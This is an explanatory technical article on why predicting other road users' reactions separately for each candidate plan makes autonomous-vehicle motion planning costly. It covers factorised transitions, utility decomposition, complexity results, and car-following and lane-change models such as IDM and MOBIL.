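# The computational cost of predicting other road users again for every candidate driving plan

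## What a planner asks of a predictor

Motion planning is the part of an automated vehicle's software that determines where the vehicle will drive over the next few seconds. The planner generates a set of possible trajectories for the vehicle it controls (the ego vehicle), estimates how each would turn out, and follows the best one. Much of what can go wrong involves other road users, or agents, so the planner depends on a predictor, a second program that forecasts where nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians will go.

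In the simplest arrangement, the predictor runs once and the planner checks every candidate trajectory against that one forecast. This takes little computation, but it is correct only if other road users would move the same way whatever the ego vehicle did. Human drivers brake for a car that pulls in ahead of them, or close the gap to keep it out. A planner that accounts for these reactions needs a separate forecast for each trajectory it considers, so the predictor has to run many times instead of once. A good deal of research on interactive driving aims to avoid this repetition.

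### One planning cycle

PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that follows its lane, is a simple example of the routine. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025) describe how it works in *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* and report that many learned planners propose worse trajectories than PDM-Closed.

The cycle starts with an observation of where the agents are, how fast they move and where the lanes run. PDM-Closed then generates 15 candidate plans by combining five target speeds, from 20 to 100 per cent of the speed limit, with three lateral positions (on the centre line of the lane and a metre to either side). It forecasts the agents' motion by assuming that each one keeps its present velocity. It then scores each candidate on criteria such as collisions, progress and comfort, and picks the one with the highest score.

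The vehicle carries out only the start of the winning plan, then takes in new observations and plans again. Control engineers call this receding-horizon control, and Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, notes that the constant replanning supplies a kind of feedback that no single plan contains. All the forecasting has to fit into the interval between plans, which can be very short. Saxena, Bae and colleagues (2019), in *Driving in Dense Traffic with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested a planner that planned six seconds of driving, took the first step and planned again. Their simulation advanced in steps of 0.2 seconds, so the planner ran five times for every second of driving.

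Four quantities determine how much work a planning cycle involves. K is the number of candidate plans, which is 15 for PDM-Closed. N is the number of agents in the forecast. Distelzweig and colleagues used the ten agents nearest to the ego vehicle in their experiments, so N = 10. T is the number of time steps from the present to the planning horizon. Plans in the planner of Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026), in *INTERACT*, cover four seconds in steps of a tenth of a second, so T = 40. This step is the spacing of points within a plan, not the interval between replans. M is the number of modes, or alternative predicted futures, per agent.

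### What a forecast contains

A constant-velocity forecast gives each agent one future, but a real driver could do any of several things. *ScePT* (Chen, Ivanovic and Pavone, 2022) gives the example of a driver who might equally well keep to the lane, change lanes, yield or overtake. Each of these futures is called a mode. Two modes can be enough for a merge. In *Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merge Scenarios* (2021), a driver in the target lane either proceeds, so that the merging car has to go in behind, or yields and lets it in ahead. A predictor that averaged the two would describe something the driver is unlikely to do.

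Early predictors handled one agent at a time. Running such a model separately for each agent produces what are called marginal predictions, and the survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) describes the problems with them. Nothing ensures that the separate forecasts are compatible. Two cars may each have a plausible future in which they take the same gap, but the combination is a crash that neither driver would allow. There are also too many combinations to consider. M modes for each of N agents give M^N combinations, so four modes and ten agents already make more than a million. A planner cannot check them all, and if it avoids every trajectory that any agent might follow, to be safe, it may have no plan left and stop the vehicle.

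Joint prediction deals with this by forecasting all the agents together. Each mode describes the whole scene with compatible trajectories, and the planner needs only a handful of modes. Chen and colleagues provide some evidence that a handful is enough. They divided scenes into small groups of interacting agents and found that fewer than ten joint modes usually held most of the probability within a group, although the number of possible modes grew exponentially with the group's size.

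An unconditioned prediction uses only sensor and map data. An ego-conditioned prediction also takes one candidate plan as given and describes what the other agents would do if the ego vehicle followed it. A joint forecast can still be unconditioned if the agents respond to each other but not to the particular plan under evaluation. During training, as Wang and colleagues explain, an ego-conditioned model receives the trajectory that the ego vehicle actually drove in the recorded data. On the road, the ego vehicle's future trajectory is not yet known, so the planner supplies its candidates and obtains a forecast for each.

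The discussion so far assumes that each candidate is a plan, meaning a fixed trajectory such as moving left now and being in the next lane after three seconds. The ego vehicle's whole future is then known before the forecast begins. A candidate can also be a policy, which is a rule for responding to other agents, such as edging towards the lane, then entering it if the car behind slows down or falling back if it does not. The ego vehicle's trajectory then depends on what the other agents do, so the software has to work out both together in a rollout, a step-by-step simulation of the scene.

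A policy is usually preferable to a fixed path because it allows for what the vehicle will learn on the way, but it is much harder to compute. Trautman shows that finding the best policy among moving agents means solving a decision problem whose dimension grows with every agent added, and treats receding-horizon control, which picks a fixed path and then keeps revising it, as the tractable substitute. Some planners compromise by arranging the ego vehicle's options as a tree, in which plans share an opening and branch later. Forecasts conditioned on two ego trajectories must then be identical for as long as the trajectories are, because otherwise the simulated drivers would react to a manoeuvre that has not begun. *Tree-structured Policy Planning with Learned Behavior Models* (2023) calls this condition causal consistency.

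### A merge with no gap

A car on a slip road may have to join a slow, packed lane. *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (2019) studies such traffic, with cars moving at around 5 metres per second and gaps that can be shorter than 2 metres. An ego vehicle 4 metres long would not fit into a 2-metre gap beside it.

With a constant-velocity forecast, the gap stays 2 metres long. Every candidate plan that enters the lane therefore ends in a predicted collision, whatever its speed or angle, and the only acceptable plan is to stay put. The next cycle brings a similar gap and the same result. A forecast conditioned on the merge might show the driver behind the gap slowing from 5 to 4 metres per second. The gap then grows by a metre every second and is 6 metres long after four seconds, which leaves the merging car a metre to spare at either end.

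Trautman and Krause (2010) described this failure in *Unfreezing the robot* for robots moving through crowds of pedestrians. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive movements. They called this the freezing robot problem, though writers on driving often call it the frozen robot problem.

Trautman's thesis argues that more accurate prediction cannot, in general, keep a robot from freezing among other agents. The planner looks for the robot path r with the lowest expected cost c(r, a₁, …, a_N), where a₁, …, a_N are the agents' paths and the cost combines the length of r with penalties for collisions. With a perfect forecast, the expectation drops out and the planner has to fit r between N fixed curves. Adding agents to the same area shrinks the free space, so the lowest attainable cost keeps rising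 with N. Uncertainty raises it further by spreading each agent over more of the space. Better forecasts therefore only raise the density at which the robot freezes. This result depends on the assumption that a₁, …, a_N stay the same whichever r the robot picks. Isele (2019), in *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic*, reaches a similar view of road traffic, where merges into gaps shorter than the vehicle can defeat a planner even with accurate predictions.

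*Interaction and Decision Making-aware Motion Planning using Branch Model Predictive Control* (2023) compares the two kinds of forecast in a single planning cycle, with an automated vehicle waiting at a junction as another car approaches at speed. If the forecast keeps the other car at a constant speed, the automated vehicle waits for it to pass, and could wait indefinitely in a steady stream of cars. If the forecast allows for the other driver slowing down, the automated vehicle pulls out ahead.

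Saxena and colleagues measured how often planners freeze or fail in related ways. In their simulated lane change, 60 cars, each 4 metres long, drove with initial gaps of 0.5 to 3 metres, and the ego vehicle had 40 seconds to get into the next lane. They tried many settings of a planner that treated the other cars as either stationary or moving at constant velocity. The best two settings succeeded in roughly 18 to 36 per cent of runs, depending on how cooperative the other drivers were, and did somewhat worse on the whole when half the cars also stopped and started at random. Planners that checked only the beginning of a trajectory for collisions drove aggressively and crashed, while those that checked most of it froze. A policy trained by trial and error in the same simulator, with no explicit forecast, succeeded in 87 to 90.5 per cent of runs without the stop-and-go traffic. The simulated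 drivers were programmed to give way with a certain probability, so the result shows that the ego vehicle could have got them to make room, but it is weaker evidence of how often real drivers would do so.

Trautman tested a real robot among pedestrians in 488 runs in a university dining hall at lunchtime. A planner without a model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best planner with one.

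However, if an ego-conditioned model has learned that people always make way, every plan looks safe, even the aggressive ones. Trautman rejects pure conditioning for crowds because it would produce an "obnoxious robot" and possibly a dangerous one. Trautman prefers a joint model in which the robot is one of the agents and expects cooperation only until the evidence suggests otherwise. The junction planner described above has a cruder safeguard, which is to limit how hard it may assume the other driver will brake.

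### Counting the work

A planning cycle contains three kinds of work, and each grows with a different quantity. DTPP, a learned planner that Distelzweig and colleagues analysed in 2025, separates them clearly. An encoder turns the map and the agents' recent movements into a numerical summary of the scene. A decoder uses this summary and the candidate plans to predict the agents' futures. A cost function then ranks the plans by comparing them with those futures.

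Encoding the scene takes longer with more agents and a larger map, but it can be done before any candidate plan enters the calculation, in which case it takes the same time for one candidate as for a thousand. Conditioning on each candidate increases the work of generating futures. With K = 15 candidate plans, N = 10 agents and T = 40 time steps, one unconditioned single-mode forecast consists of N × T = 400 agent positions, while fifteen ego-conditioned forecasts consist of K × N × T = 6,000. The computation per position depends on the model. It is very small if every agent moves by a separate formula (a factorised transition), larger if interactive rules such as car-following link the agents, and larger still if a large neural network produces each step.

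Every plan has to be compared with every agent at every step, which takes K × N × T comparisons, again 6,000 here, whether or not the forecasts are conditioned on the plan. Each comparison is a small geometric test of whether two outlines overlap.

Total computation is the sum of all these operations. Latency is the time between the observation and the finished plan, and it has to fit into the planning cycle. Parallel hardware such as a graphics processor can shorten latency by working on many candidates at once, but it doesn't reduce total computation. The operations still use energy and occupy a processor that other parts of the vehicle may need.

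Distelzweig and colleagues report timings for INTERACT, a planner that forecasts how other road users would react to each of five representative plans. Generating one plan takes 32.6 milliseconds, each step of the prediction network takes 17.2, and refining the plan against the forecast takes 31.8. The network needs ten steps, each forecasting half a second, to cover the horizon, so prediction takes 172 of the roughly 236 milliseconds spent on each plan. Processing the five plans one after another would take nearly 1.2 seconds, while processing them in parallel, on hardware with room for all five, would take little more than 236 milliseconds.

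Parallel hardware cannot run the ten prediction steps at the same time, because each starts from the positions that the previous one produced. It also cannot evaluate candidate plans at the same time if the planner has to generate them in sequence. Chen, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Joint Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, contrast planners that draw a batch of candidates and forecast for all of them with planners that repeatedly improve one plan. An iterative planner can find a finer trajectory, but it evaluates many more plans and needs the result of each before it can evaluate the next.

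## Why independent agents make planning cheap

A constant-velocity forecast uses only a car's current position and velocity to predict where it will be in two seconds. More elaborate models can also predict a car's motion without information about the rest of the scene, and much of planners' speed comes from this.

The technical term for it is a factorised transition. Let s be the state of the whole scene, made up of a state sᵢ (position, speed, heading) for each road user i, with the ego vehicle as number 0. Let aᵢ be what road user i does during one time step, such as braking, and let a prime mark the state at the end of the step. The transition is factorised if

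p(s′ | s, a) = ∏ᵢ pᵢ(sᵢ′ | sᵢ, aᵢ).

If road users are independent, the probability of the next scene is a product with one term for each road user, and each term contains only that road user's own state and action. *Scaling Up Decentralized MDPs Through Heuristic Search* (Dibangoye, Amato and Doniec, 2012) uses this definition for teams of robots, where the planner chooses every robot's action. A driving planner chooses only its own car's action, a₀, so for the other road users to be independent over a whole forecast, each one's action must also depend only on its own state. If drivers react to the cars around them, the product can still hold within a single time step, but their futures become linked over several steps.

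Under the strict version, the software can multiply the formula over all T steps and group the terms by agent. Each agent then has its own chain of probabilities from the present to the planning horizon, and the predictor can compute each chain separately.

### Two independences and two savings

The factorised transition assumes that agents ignore both the ego vehicle and each other. The first assumption lets the planner use a single forecast for all K candidate plans. The second lets the predictor describe each agent's M modes separately, without working out which modes of different agents occur together.

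A planner might compare K = 30 candidate plans while predicting N = 20 agents over T = 80 time steps of 0.1 seconds each (eight seconds in total). With one future per agent, a single forecast contains 1,600 agent-steps, where an agent-step is the state of one agent at one time step. Making a separate forecast for each plan raises the total to 48,000 agent-steps.

If each agent has M = 3 modes and the agents ignore each other, N × M = 60 separate futures describe everything that could happen. If they respond to each other, one agent's trajectory may depend on the modes of all the others, and there are 3²⁰ joint futures, about 3.5 billion.

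| Do agents respond to the ego vehicle? | Do agents respond to each other? | Agent-steps with one mode per agent | Futures with M modes per agent | Futures in the example (M = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | N × T = 1,600 | N × M separate | 60 |
| No | Yes | N × T = 1,600 | up to M^N joint | 3.5 billion |
| Yes | No | K × N × T = 48,000 | K × N × M separate | 1,800 |
| Yes | Yes | K × N × T = 48,000 | up to K × M^N joint | 105 billion |

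With one mode per agent, independence between the agents does not change the number of agent-steps, but each step takes less computation because the predictor does not have to process an agent's neighbours. With three modes per agent, independence between the agents divides the number of futures by about 58 million, while independence from the ego vehicle divides it by 30. The practical saving from independence between agents is much smaller, because no planner lists all 3.5 billion futures. Joint predictors keep a handful of likely ones, or the planner draws a random sample, so interaction between agents mostly reduces coverage of unlikely combinations. The factor of 30 is harder to avoid, because the planner has to evaluate all 30 candidates.

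In an intermediate case, agents respond to the ego vehicle but not to each other. Once the plan is fixed, their futures are independent, so the predictor can compute each agent's response to the plan separately.

### Scoring a fixed plan

With the most common cost functions, the planner can score a fixed plan without combining the sixty separate futures in every possible way. If it had to combine them, the separate futures would be of little use.

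Write τ for the ego vehicle's planned trajectory and ξᵢ for the trajectory of agent i. Suppose that the cost of the plan is a sum with one term per agent, for instance a penalty for each agent that the ego vehicle passes too closely:

C(τ, ξ₁, …, ξ_N) = Σᵢ cᵢ(τ, ξᵢ).

The expected cost is then the sum of the separate expectations, E[C] = Σᵢ E[cᵢ(τ, ξᵢ)]. The planner finds each one by averaging cᵢ over the three modes of agent i, weighted by their probabilities. Sixty evaluations per plan give exactly the same number as an average over all 3.5 billion combinations. The average of a sum always equals the sum of the averages, so this holds even if the agents' futures depend on each other, provided that the probabilities for each agent taken alone are right.

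The probability of avoiding every collision needs the stronger assumption. If qᵢ is the probability that agent i's trajectory hits the plan, and the agents are independent, then

P(no collision) = ∏ᵢ (1 − qᵢ).

With 20 agents and a 1 per cent risk of conflict from each, the product gives a probability of no collision of about 0.82. Without independence, the same individual risks can give quite different totals. The probability of no collision is 0.99 if a single event, such as a changing traffic light, would send all 20 agents into the ego vehicle's path together, and 0.80 if no two conflicts can happen together. The expected number of agents in conflict with the plan is the sum of the individual risks, which is 0.2 in all three cases. This sum is also an upper limit on the probability of a collision, however the agents are related. A planner can therefore use the sum instead of the product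 as a cautious estimate of risk when the agents may not be independent.

### When the candidate is a policy

These shortcuts depend on knowing the ego vehicle's trajectory in advance. If the ego vehicle follows a policy instead, its trajectory is not known in advance, and agents that don't otherwise affect each other become linked through the ego vehicle.

A car approaches a crossing with a pedestrian on the left and a cyclist coming from the right. Neither reacts to the other or to the car. The car's policy is to brake if the pedestrian steps off the kerb and to drive on otherwise. If the pedestrian steps out, the car stops short and the cyclist passes safely in front of it. If the pedestrian stays put, the car and the cyclist reach the crossing at the same moment. The pedestrian therefore affects whether the car hits the cyclist, even though the pedestrian has no influence on where the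 cyclist goes.

In the notation above, the fixed τ becomes a function τ(ξ₁, …, ξ_N), so the cost term for the cyclist also depends on the pedestrian's trajectory, and the sum no longer splits into 60 separate averages. The forecasts don't change, because the agents still ignore the car, so the predictor still runs only once. But the planner now has to simulate the ego vehicle and score the outcome for combinations of the agents' trajectories, usually a sample of them.

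Singh and Cohn's *How to Dynamically Merge Markov Decision Processes* analyses a general form of this problem. A Markov decision process is a decision problem in which the next state depends only on the present state and the chosen action. The paper considers several of these running in parallel, with transition probabilities that multiply and payoffs that add. If the controller can choose an action for each problem separately, it can solve each one on its own. Usually, though, an action in one problem limits the choices in the others. Driving is an extreme case because the ego vehicle can take only one action at a time, and that action applies to every agent's problem.

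Singh and Cohn also showed that the sum of the values the controller could achieve in each problem alone is an upper bound on what it can achieve in all of them together, because the separate solutions ignore the conflict over actions. They ran tests on a small grid where a simulated creature had to find food and avoid a predator. Each task alone had 625 states, and the two together had 15,625. A rule that chose each move by adding up the values from the separate tasks needed no further computation but performed well below the optimum. Solving the combined problem from scratch took nearly a million updates, compared with fewer than 5,000 for either task alone. Singh and Cohn's own algorithm used the separate solutions as bounds, discarded actions that could not be best, and found the optimum four to five times faster than solving from scratch.

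### Solving for one agent at a time

Utility decomposition makes planning faster by allowing this error. The planner solves the problem of driving past one agent, then reuses the solution for every agent in the scene.

In *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions*, Schratter, Bouton and colleagues (2019) treated pedestrians as independent in a system that brakes for them. They described the car by 145 combinations of speed and position in the lane, and a pedestrian by 10,395 combinations of position, speed and direction. That makes about 1.5 million states, few enough to solve in advance and store in a table. A table for two pedestrians would need 10,395 times as many, or nearly 16 billion. Their planner instead looks up each pedestrian separately in the one-pedestrian table and combines the results.

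The entries in such a table are values Q(s, a), the total reward that the car can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Bouton, Julian and colleagues (2018), in *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning*, compare two ways of combining the values Qᵢ for the individual agents:

Q(s, a) ≈ Σᵢ Qᵢ(sᵢ, a) or Q(s, a) ≈ minᵢ Qᵢ(sᵢ, a).

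The sum gives a pedestrian in danger the same weight as one well clear of the car. Schratter and colleagues chose the minimum because it depends only on the pedestrian whom the action threatens most. Either way, the planner evaluates one value per agent for each action, so the computation grows linearly with the number of agents, whereas the number of joint states grows exponentially.

Bouton and colleagues tested both rules in a simulation of a pedestrian crossing partly hidden behind an obstacle, with up to ten pedestrians. The pedestrians walked at about 1 metre per second, changed speed at random and did not react to the car. The car received a reward of 1 for getting past the crossing, a penalty of 1 for a collision, and nothing if it had not got through after 20 seconds. The comparison covered only policies that caused no collisions in a thousand simulations. The fastest of these took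 9.65 seconds on average with the minimum and 10.06 with the sum. A neural network trained directly on the ten-pedestrian problem, with the same number of training examples, took 10.70 seconds. With this limited training, the network solved the full problem too poorly to match the policies built from a good solution to the simple one.

The method's weakness is that each Qᵢ assumes the car will go on to do whatever is best for agent i alone. Suppose the car keeps its speed for one more step, after which pedestrian A will be safe if it brakes and pedestrian B will be safe if it accelerates. Both separate values for keeping speed are high, so their sum and minimum are high too, but no next action protects both pedestrians. Bouton and colleagues call such estimates "selfish". With their rewards, and with pedestrians who ignore the car and each other, each extra pedestrian adds a hazard and removes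 none. The minimum can therefore overestimate the true value but never underestimate it, apart from errors in training.

Russell and Zimdars, in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that summing the separate values leads to the best overall policy if they are learned by a method called Sarsa, but not if they are learned by Q-learning, the usual method. Q-learning assumes that the next action will be the best one for the subproblem in question, whereas Sarsa uses the action that the controller actually takes after weighing all the subproblems. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a difficulty with using Sarsa when each learner observes only part of the state. The action taken depends on the whole scene, so a learner that observes only a single pedestrian cannot accurately estimate the action's consequences.

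Bouton and colleagues also trained a second network to correct the combined value. It takes the states of all the pedestrians, up to ten, and adds a term δ(s, a) to the sum or the minimum. It needed much less random exploration than a network trained from scratch, because the approximation was already roughly right. With the correction, the fastest collision-free policy crossed in 8.38 seconds using the minimum and 9.84 seconds using the sum. Treating the pedestrians separately had therefore slowed the better policy by more than a second per crossing. The correction requires computing over the whole scene again, but this takes only one pass through a small network per decision.

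Solving for a larger group of road users at once can also reduce the error. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments* (Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2019) solves a junction with one other car, one pedestrian and one obstacle, so the solution covers situations such as the car giving way to the pedestrian. The planner splits a busy junction into every combination of one car, one pedestrian and one obstacle, and takes the minimum over all of them. The amount of computation is linear in the number of cars if the number of pedestrians is fixed, but it grows with the product of the two if both increase. With seven cars, going from one pedestrian to five raises the number of combinations for each obstacle from seven to 35.

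This planner made a decision every tenth of a second, and with one pedestrian in the scene it could handle at most seven cars in that time. Deciding every half-second or evaluating the combinations in parallel would raise the limit. Bouton and colleagues also warn that the minimum could be too cautious in crowds. Because their agents respond to one another, the argument that the minimum is always optimistic doesn't hold. For example, a car stuck behind a stationary one appears free to drive on in its own small scene, so the planner may wait for it unnecessarily.

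### What complexity theory says about independence

Theorists have used a model called the decentralised Markov decision process to study the value of independence for teams of robots. In this model, several controllers share one goal, and each acts on its own observations. Together, the observations reveal the complete state, but the controllers can't pool them while they act. The task is to find the best set of policies in advance.

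*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, by Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, proves that this task is NEXP-complete for three or more controllers. This means it is as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. No algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time, and an exact algorithm will probably need doubly exponential time in the worst case. The same result holds for two controllers if their pooled observations may not reveal the full state.

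Planning for several controllers is easier when they are independent. Goldman and Zilberstein showed in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* that the problem becomes NP-complete if each controller's state transitions and observations depend only on its own state and action. A controller then learns nothing about the others from its past observations, so its policy can depend only on its current state and the time. For a controller with ten possible observations and five time steps, that policy is a table with 50 entries, while one based on the full history would need more than 100,000.

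NP-complete problems can still be very hard, and Dibangoye and colleagues described the existing exact algorithms for this class as inefficient in practice before presenting one that handled up to ten agents. The remaining difficulty comes from the shared reward. Two robots trying to meet may move independently, but the best destination for one depends on where the other is going. If the reward is also a sum of separate rewards, one for each agent, the problem splits into ordinary decision processes that can be solved separately.

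An automated vehicle's planner faces a different problem because it chooses actions for only one vehicle. Other drivers are part of the environment, however they behave, and the planner does not have to find policies for them, so the decision process has a single controller. Bernstein and colleagues note that such a process can be solved in polynomial time if the controller observes the full state. Otherwise, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which probably rules out a polynomial-time solution but is still thought to be easier than NEXP. The NEXP result therefore does not show that planning for one vehicle among reacting drivers is that hard.

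The polynomial result does not make the vehicle's problem easy, because the time is polynomial in the number of states, which grows exponentially with the number of agents. The pedestrian tables of Schratter and colleagues illustrate this growth.

### Fixed futures in a fast planner

Modern planners can use independence without solving anything in advance. *BoT-Drive* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner that searches a tree of possible manoeuvres for the ego vehicle while allowing for uncertainty about other drivers' intentions. For each manoeuvre and each sampled scenario, it simulates the relevant agents with driver models, including car-following and lane-changing rules. The simulation runs in steps of 0.2 seconds, for two seconds if the ego vehicle stays in its lane and four if it changes lanes. The same agent may move differently in different branches of the tree, and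 the planner has to simulate it in each one.

A successor, *Vec-QMDP* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026), drops these repeated simulations. A neural network first predicts several possible trajectories for each agent. The planner then draws 64 scenarios, each containing one trajectory per agent, which stays fixed from the root of the search tree onwards. The ego vehicle can choose from nine manoeuvres, with three lateral positions on each of three paths. Each manoeuvre lasts two seconds and the horizon is eight seconds, so there are up to 9⁴ = 6,561 manoeuvre sequences per scenario, or about 420,000 across all 64, and none of them needs a new prediction.

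During each manoeuvre, the ego vehicle adjusts its speed to the traffic ahead, so its trajectory depends on the other agents. A search within one complete scenario accounts for the coupling between the pedestrian and the cyclist described earlier, because both their trajectories are known in that scenario.

Fixed trajectories also make collision checks faster. For every time step, the planner groups the agents' predicted outlines into nested rectangles, a structure called an STR-tree. To check a position of the ego vehicle, it compares the vehicle's outline with the largest rectangles first and skips everything inside those that the outline misses. Only the few agents that remain need an exact geometric test. Since the agents are in the same places in every branch, the planner builds the trees once and reuses them throughout the search. Building them takes about 1 millisecond of the 14-millisecond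 total planning time. If the agents reacted, their positions would differ from branch to branch, and the planner would have to update the trees each time.

Jin and colleagues measured speed in tree branches simulated per millisecond. Vec-QMDP was 227 times as fast as Hi-Drive in light traffic and 1,073 times as fast in dense traffic. Hi-Drive, an earlier name for BoT-Drive, processes the tree serially. For this comparison, both planners received the same predicted trajectories, so the speed-up comes from processing fixed futures more efficiently and excludes any savings from no longer simulating drivers' reactions. Vec-QMDP ran on eight processor cores, each handling eight scenarios at once, which accounts for a factor of 64 at most. Much of the rest presumably comes from storing data more compactly in memory and from the collision index. Vec-QMDP was also about 155 times as fast as HyP-DESPOT,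 a parallel version of Hi-Drive that also used eight threads.

The difference in planning time is smaller but still large. Vec-QMDP takes 14 milliseconds and Hi-Drive takes 503. With prediction included, Vec-QMDP takes 65 milliseconds, so one run of the predictor takes about 51, more than three times as long as the whole search. Running it separately for each of the nine opening manoeuvres, one after another, would take about 460 milliseconds. On nuPlan, a driving benchmark based on recorded traffic, Vec-QMDP scored 84.2 on a set of difficult scenes with reactive traffic, slightly above Hi-Drive's 83.1.

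The planner is faster this way, but it cannot represent its influence on other drivers. In the merge with no gap, the predictor might give the car behind the gap a 30 per cent chance of slowing down. That car then slows in roughly 30 per cent of the scenarios, whether the ego vehicle moves towards the gap or waits. The planner therefore doesn't account for moving over making the other driver yield, and in the remaining scenarios that plan ends in a collision.

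The search also assumes that all uncertainty disappears after the first manoeuvre, an approximation known as QMDP. In each scenario, the planner picks the best continuation as if every agent's future actions were known. Averaging these results over the scenarios overestimates the value of a manoeuvre, much as utility decomposition does by assuming a separate best continuation for each agent. QMDP also assigns no value to learning other drivers' intentions through a manoeuvre, which Jin and colleagues name as the planner's main limitation. A human driver might edge towards the next lane to find out whether the car behind will make room. In a planner with fixed futures, edging over would reveal nothing even without QMDP, because the simulated car behind never responds.

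## How interactive rules couple agents and remove the saving

The simulated car behind will respond to a merge only if its acceleration depends on the gap in front of it. Traffic engineers have long used rules of this kind to simulate roads, and many planners now use the same rules as driver models. The rules for following a car, changing lanes and giving way at a junction are quick to compute. The total computation becomes large because each rule uses the current states of other road users, and those states may depend on the ego vehicle's plan.

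### Following the car ahead

Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000) presented a common car-following rule, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*. It sets a car's acceleration to

dv/dt = A [1 − (v/v\*)⁴ − (g\*/g)²], with g\* = g₀ + hv + vΔv / (2√(AB)).

Here v is the car's speed, g is the gap to the car ahead, and Δv is how much faster the car is going than the one ahead. The other symbols describe the driver: v\* is the desired speed, A the maximum acceleration, B a comfortable braking rate, g₀ the minimum gap and h the preferred time gap. For a normal motorway driver, Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2008), in *Agents for Traffic Simulation*, give v\* = 120 km/h, h = 1.5 s, g₀ = 2 m, A = 1.4 m/s² and B = 2 m/s².

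On an empty road, the last term in the brackets vanishes, so the driver accelerates at A from a standstill and eases off as the speed approaches v\*. In traffic, this term makes the driver brake when the actual gap g is small compared with the desired gap g\*. The desired gap grows with speed, and grows further if the driver is catching up with the car ahead.

The formula uses the driver's own speed and the position and speed of only one other road user, the car directly ahead. It takes so little arithmetic that in 2000 Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing could simulate about 100,000 vehicles in real time on an ordinary workstation. But the car ahead is also following a car, and so on up the line. Kesting and colleagues therefore describe a line of traffic as a "(locally) coupled system" of equations, so the software has to advance all the cars together.

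### How a merge spreads backwards

Suppose a car is driving at 15 m/s, 40 metres behind another car with the same speed. Its driver has a desired speed of 20 m/s, a time gap of 1.5 seconds, a minimum gap of 2 metres and a maximum acceleration of 1 m/s². With no speed difference, the desired gap is 2 + 1.5 × 15 = 24.5 metres, and the acceleration is

1 − (15/20)⁴ − (24.5/40)² = 1 − 0.32 − 0.38 ≈ +0.3 m/s².

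The ego vehicle now moves into the gap at the same speed and leaves 15 metres behind it. The acceleration becomes

1 − (15/20)⁴ − (24.5/15)² = 1 − 0.32 − 2.67 ≈ −2.0 m/s².

The follower was speeding up gently and now has to brake. Kesting and colleagues give 0.1 to 0.2 seconds as a typical time step for the IDM. With steps of 0.2 seconds, the follower ends the first step 0.46 m/s slower and 5 centimetres further back than in the forecast without the merge. The model computes the next car's acceleration from that changed state, so that car reacts one step later. If it was also driving at 15 m/s with a 40-metre gap, and B is 2 m/s², its acceleration in the second step falls from 0.30 to 0.22 m/s². A third car's acceleration changes in the third step, but by only about 0.003 m/s². After t steps, up to t followers differ from the old forecast.

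The cars further back react only slightly at first, but the differences add up. If the cars ahead all keep to 15 m/s, the first follower is a little under a metre behind its old forecast after one second, and more than 6 metres behind after four. A plan checked against the old forecast would therefore rely on a position for that car that is wrong by more than the car's length.

Real drivers may brake less than this. Treiber and Kesting (2010), in *An Open-Source Microscopic Traffic Simulator*, point out that the IDM overreacts to the very small gaps left by cars cutting in, and refer to a modified version that corrects this. In the packed traffic described earlier, with cars moving at 5 m/s and gaps of 2 metres, the formula gives nearly −22 m/s² for the driver in this example, more than twice what a car's brakes can achieve. Without a limit on braking, the planner would predict that the other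 car stops impossibly fast, and might accept a merge that no real driver could make room for.

### Changing lanes

MOBIL, short for "Minimizing Overall Braking Induced by Lane Changes", determines when a simulated car changes lanes. It uses the IDM to compare accelerations before and after the change. Let c be the car that might change lanes, n the car that would be behind it in the new lane, and o the car behind it now. A tilde marks an acceleration after the change. Treiber and Kesting give two conditions, one for safety and one for whether the change is worthwhile:

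ã_n ≥ −b_safe

(ã_c − a_c) + w [(ã_n − a_n) + (ã_o − a_o)] > θ.

The safety condition limits how hard the new follower has to brake. Kesting and colleagues set this limit, b_safe, to about 4 m/s², so the merge above, which makes the follower brake at 2 m/s², would pass. With both cars at 15 m/s, the rule allows gaps down to about 11 metres. If the car changing lanes is travelling at only 10 m/s, the shortest allowed gap rises to about 24 metres because the follower is closing in on it.

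In the other condition, θ is a small threshold that prevents pointless changes, and w is a politeness factor. A driver with w = 0 considers only their own acceleration, while one with w = 1 gives each of the two followers' accelerations as much weight as their own. In the merge above, the new follower's acceleration drops by 2.3 m/s², which counts as 0.46 m/s² when w = 0.2. The merging driver must therefore gain more than 0.46 m/s² plus the threshold, minus any weighted benefit to the car left behind.

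The rule depends on the states of four other cars, the one ahead and the one behind in each of the two lanes. The leaders don't appear in the conditions, but the followers' accelerations depend on them. Each possible lane change takes six evaluations of the IDM, which is still very little computation.

A lane change is a yes-or-no decision, however, so a slight difference in speed or position can change the outcome. When the ego vehicle merges, the follower may change lanes instead of braking. The cars behind it in the new lane then have a new leader, so the disturbance spreads sideways as well as backwards.

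### Giving way at a junction

A driver waiting on a side road has to choose a gap in the traffic on the main road. In the classical models that Abhishek, Boon and Mandjes (2018) extend in *Generalized gap acceptance models for unsignalized intersections*, the driver accepts any gap longer than a fixed critical gap. *Fast Long-Term Multi-Scenario Prediction for Maneuver Planning at Unsignalized Intersections* (Mertens, Ruof and colleagues, 2024) gives this critical gap as about 6 seconds for crossing the main road and 4 for joining it. *TRANSIMS traffic flow characteristics* describes a similar rule in a traffic simulator. A vehicle at a give-way sign goes only if the gap in every lane that conflicts with its path is at least three times the speed of the next vehicle in that lane. Applying the rule therefore requires the position and speed of the next vehicle in every conflicting lane.

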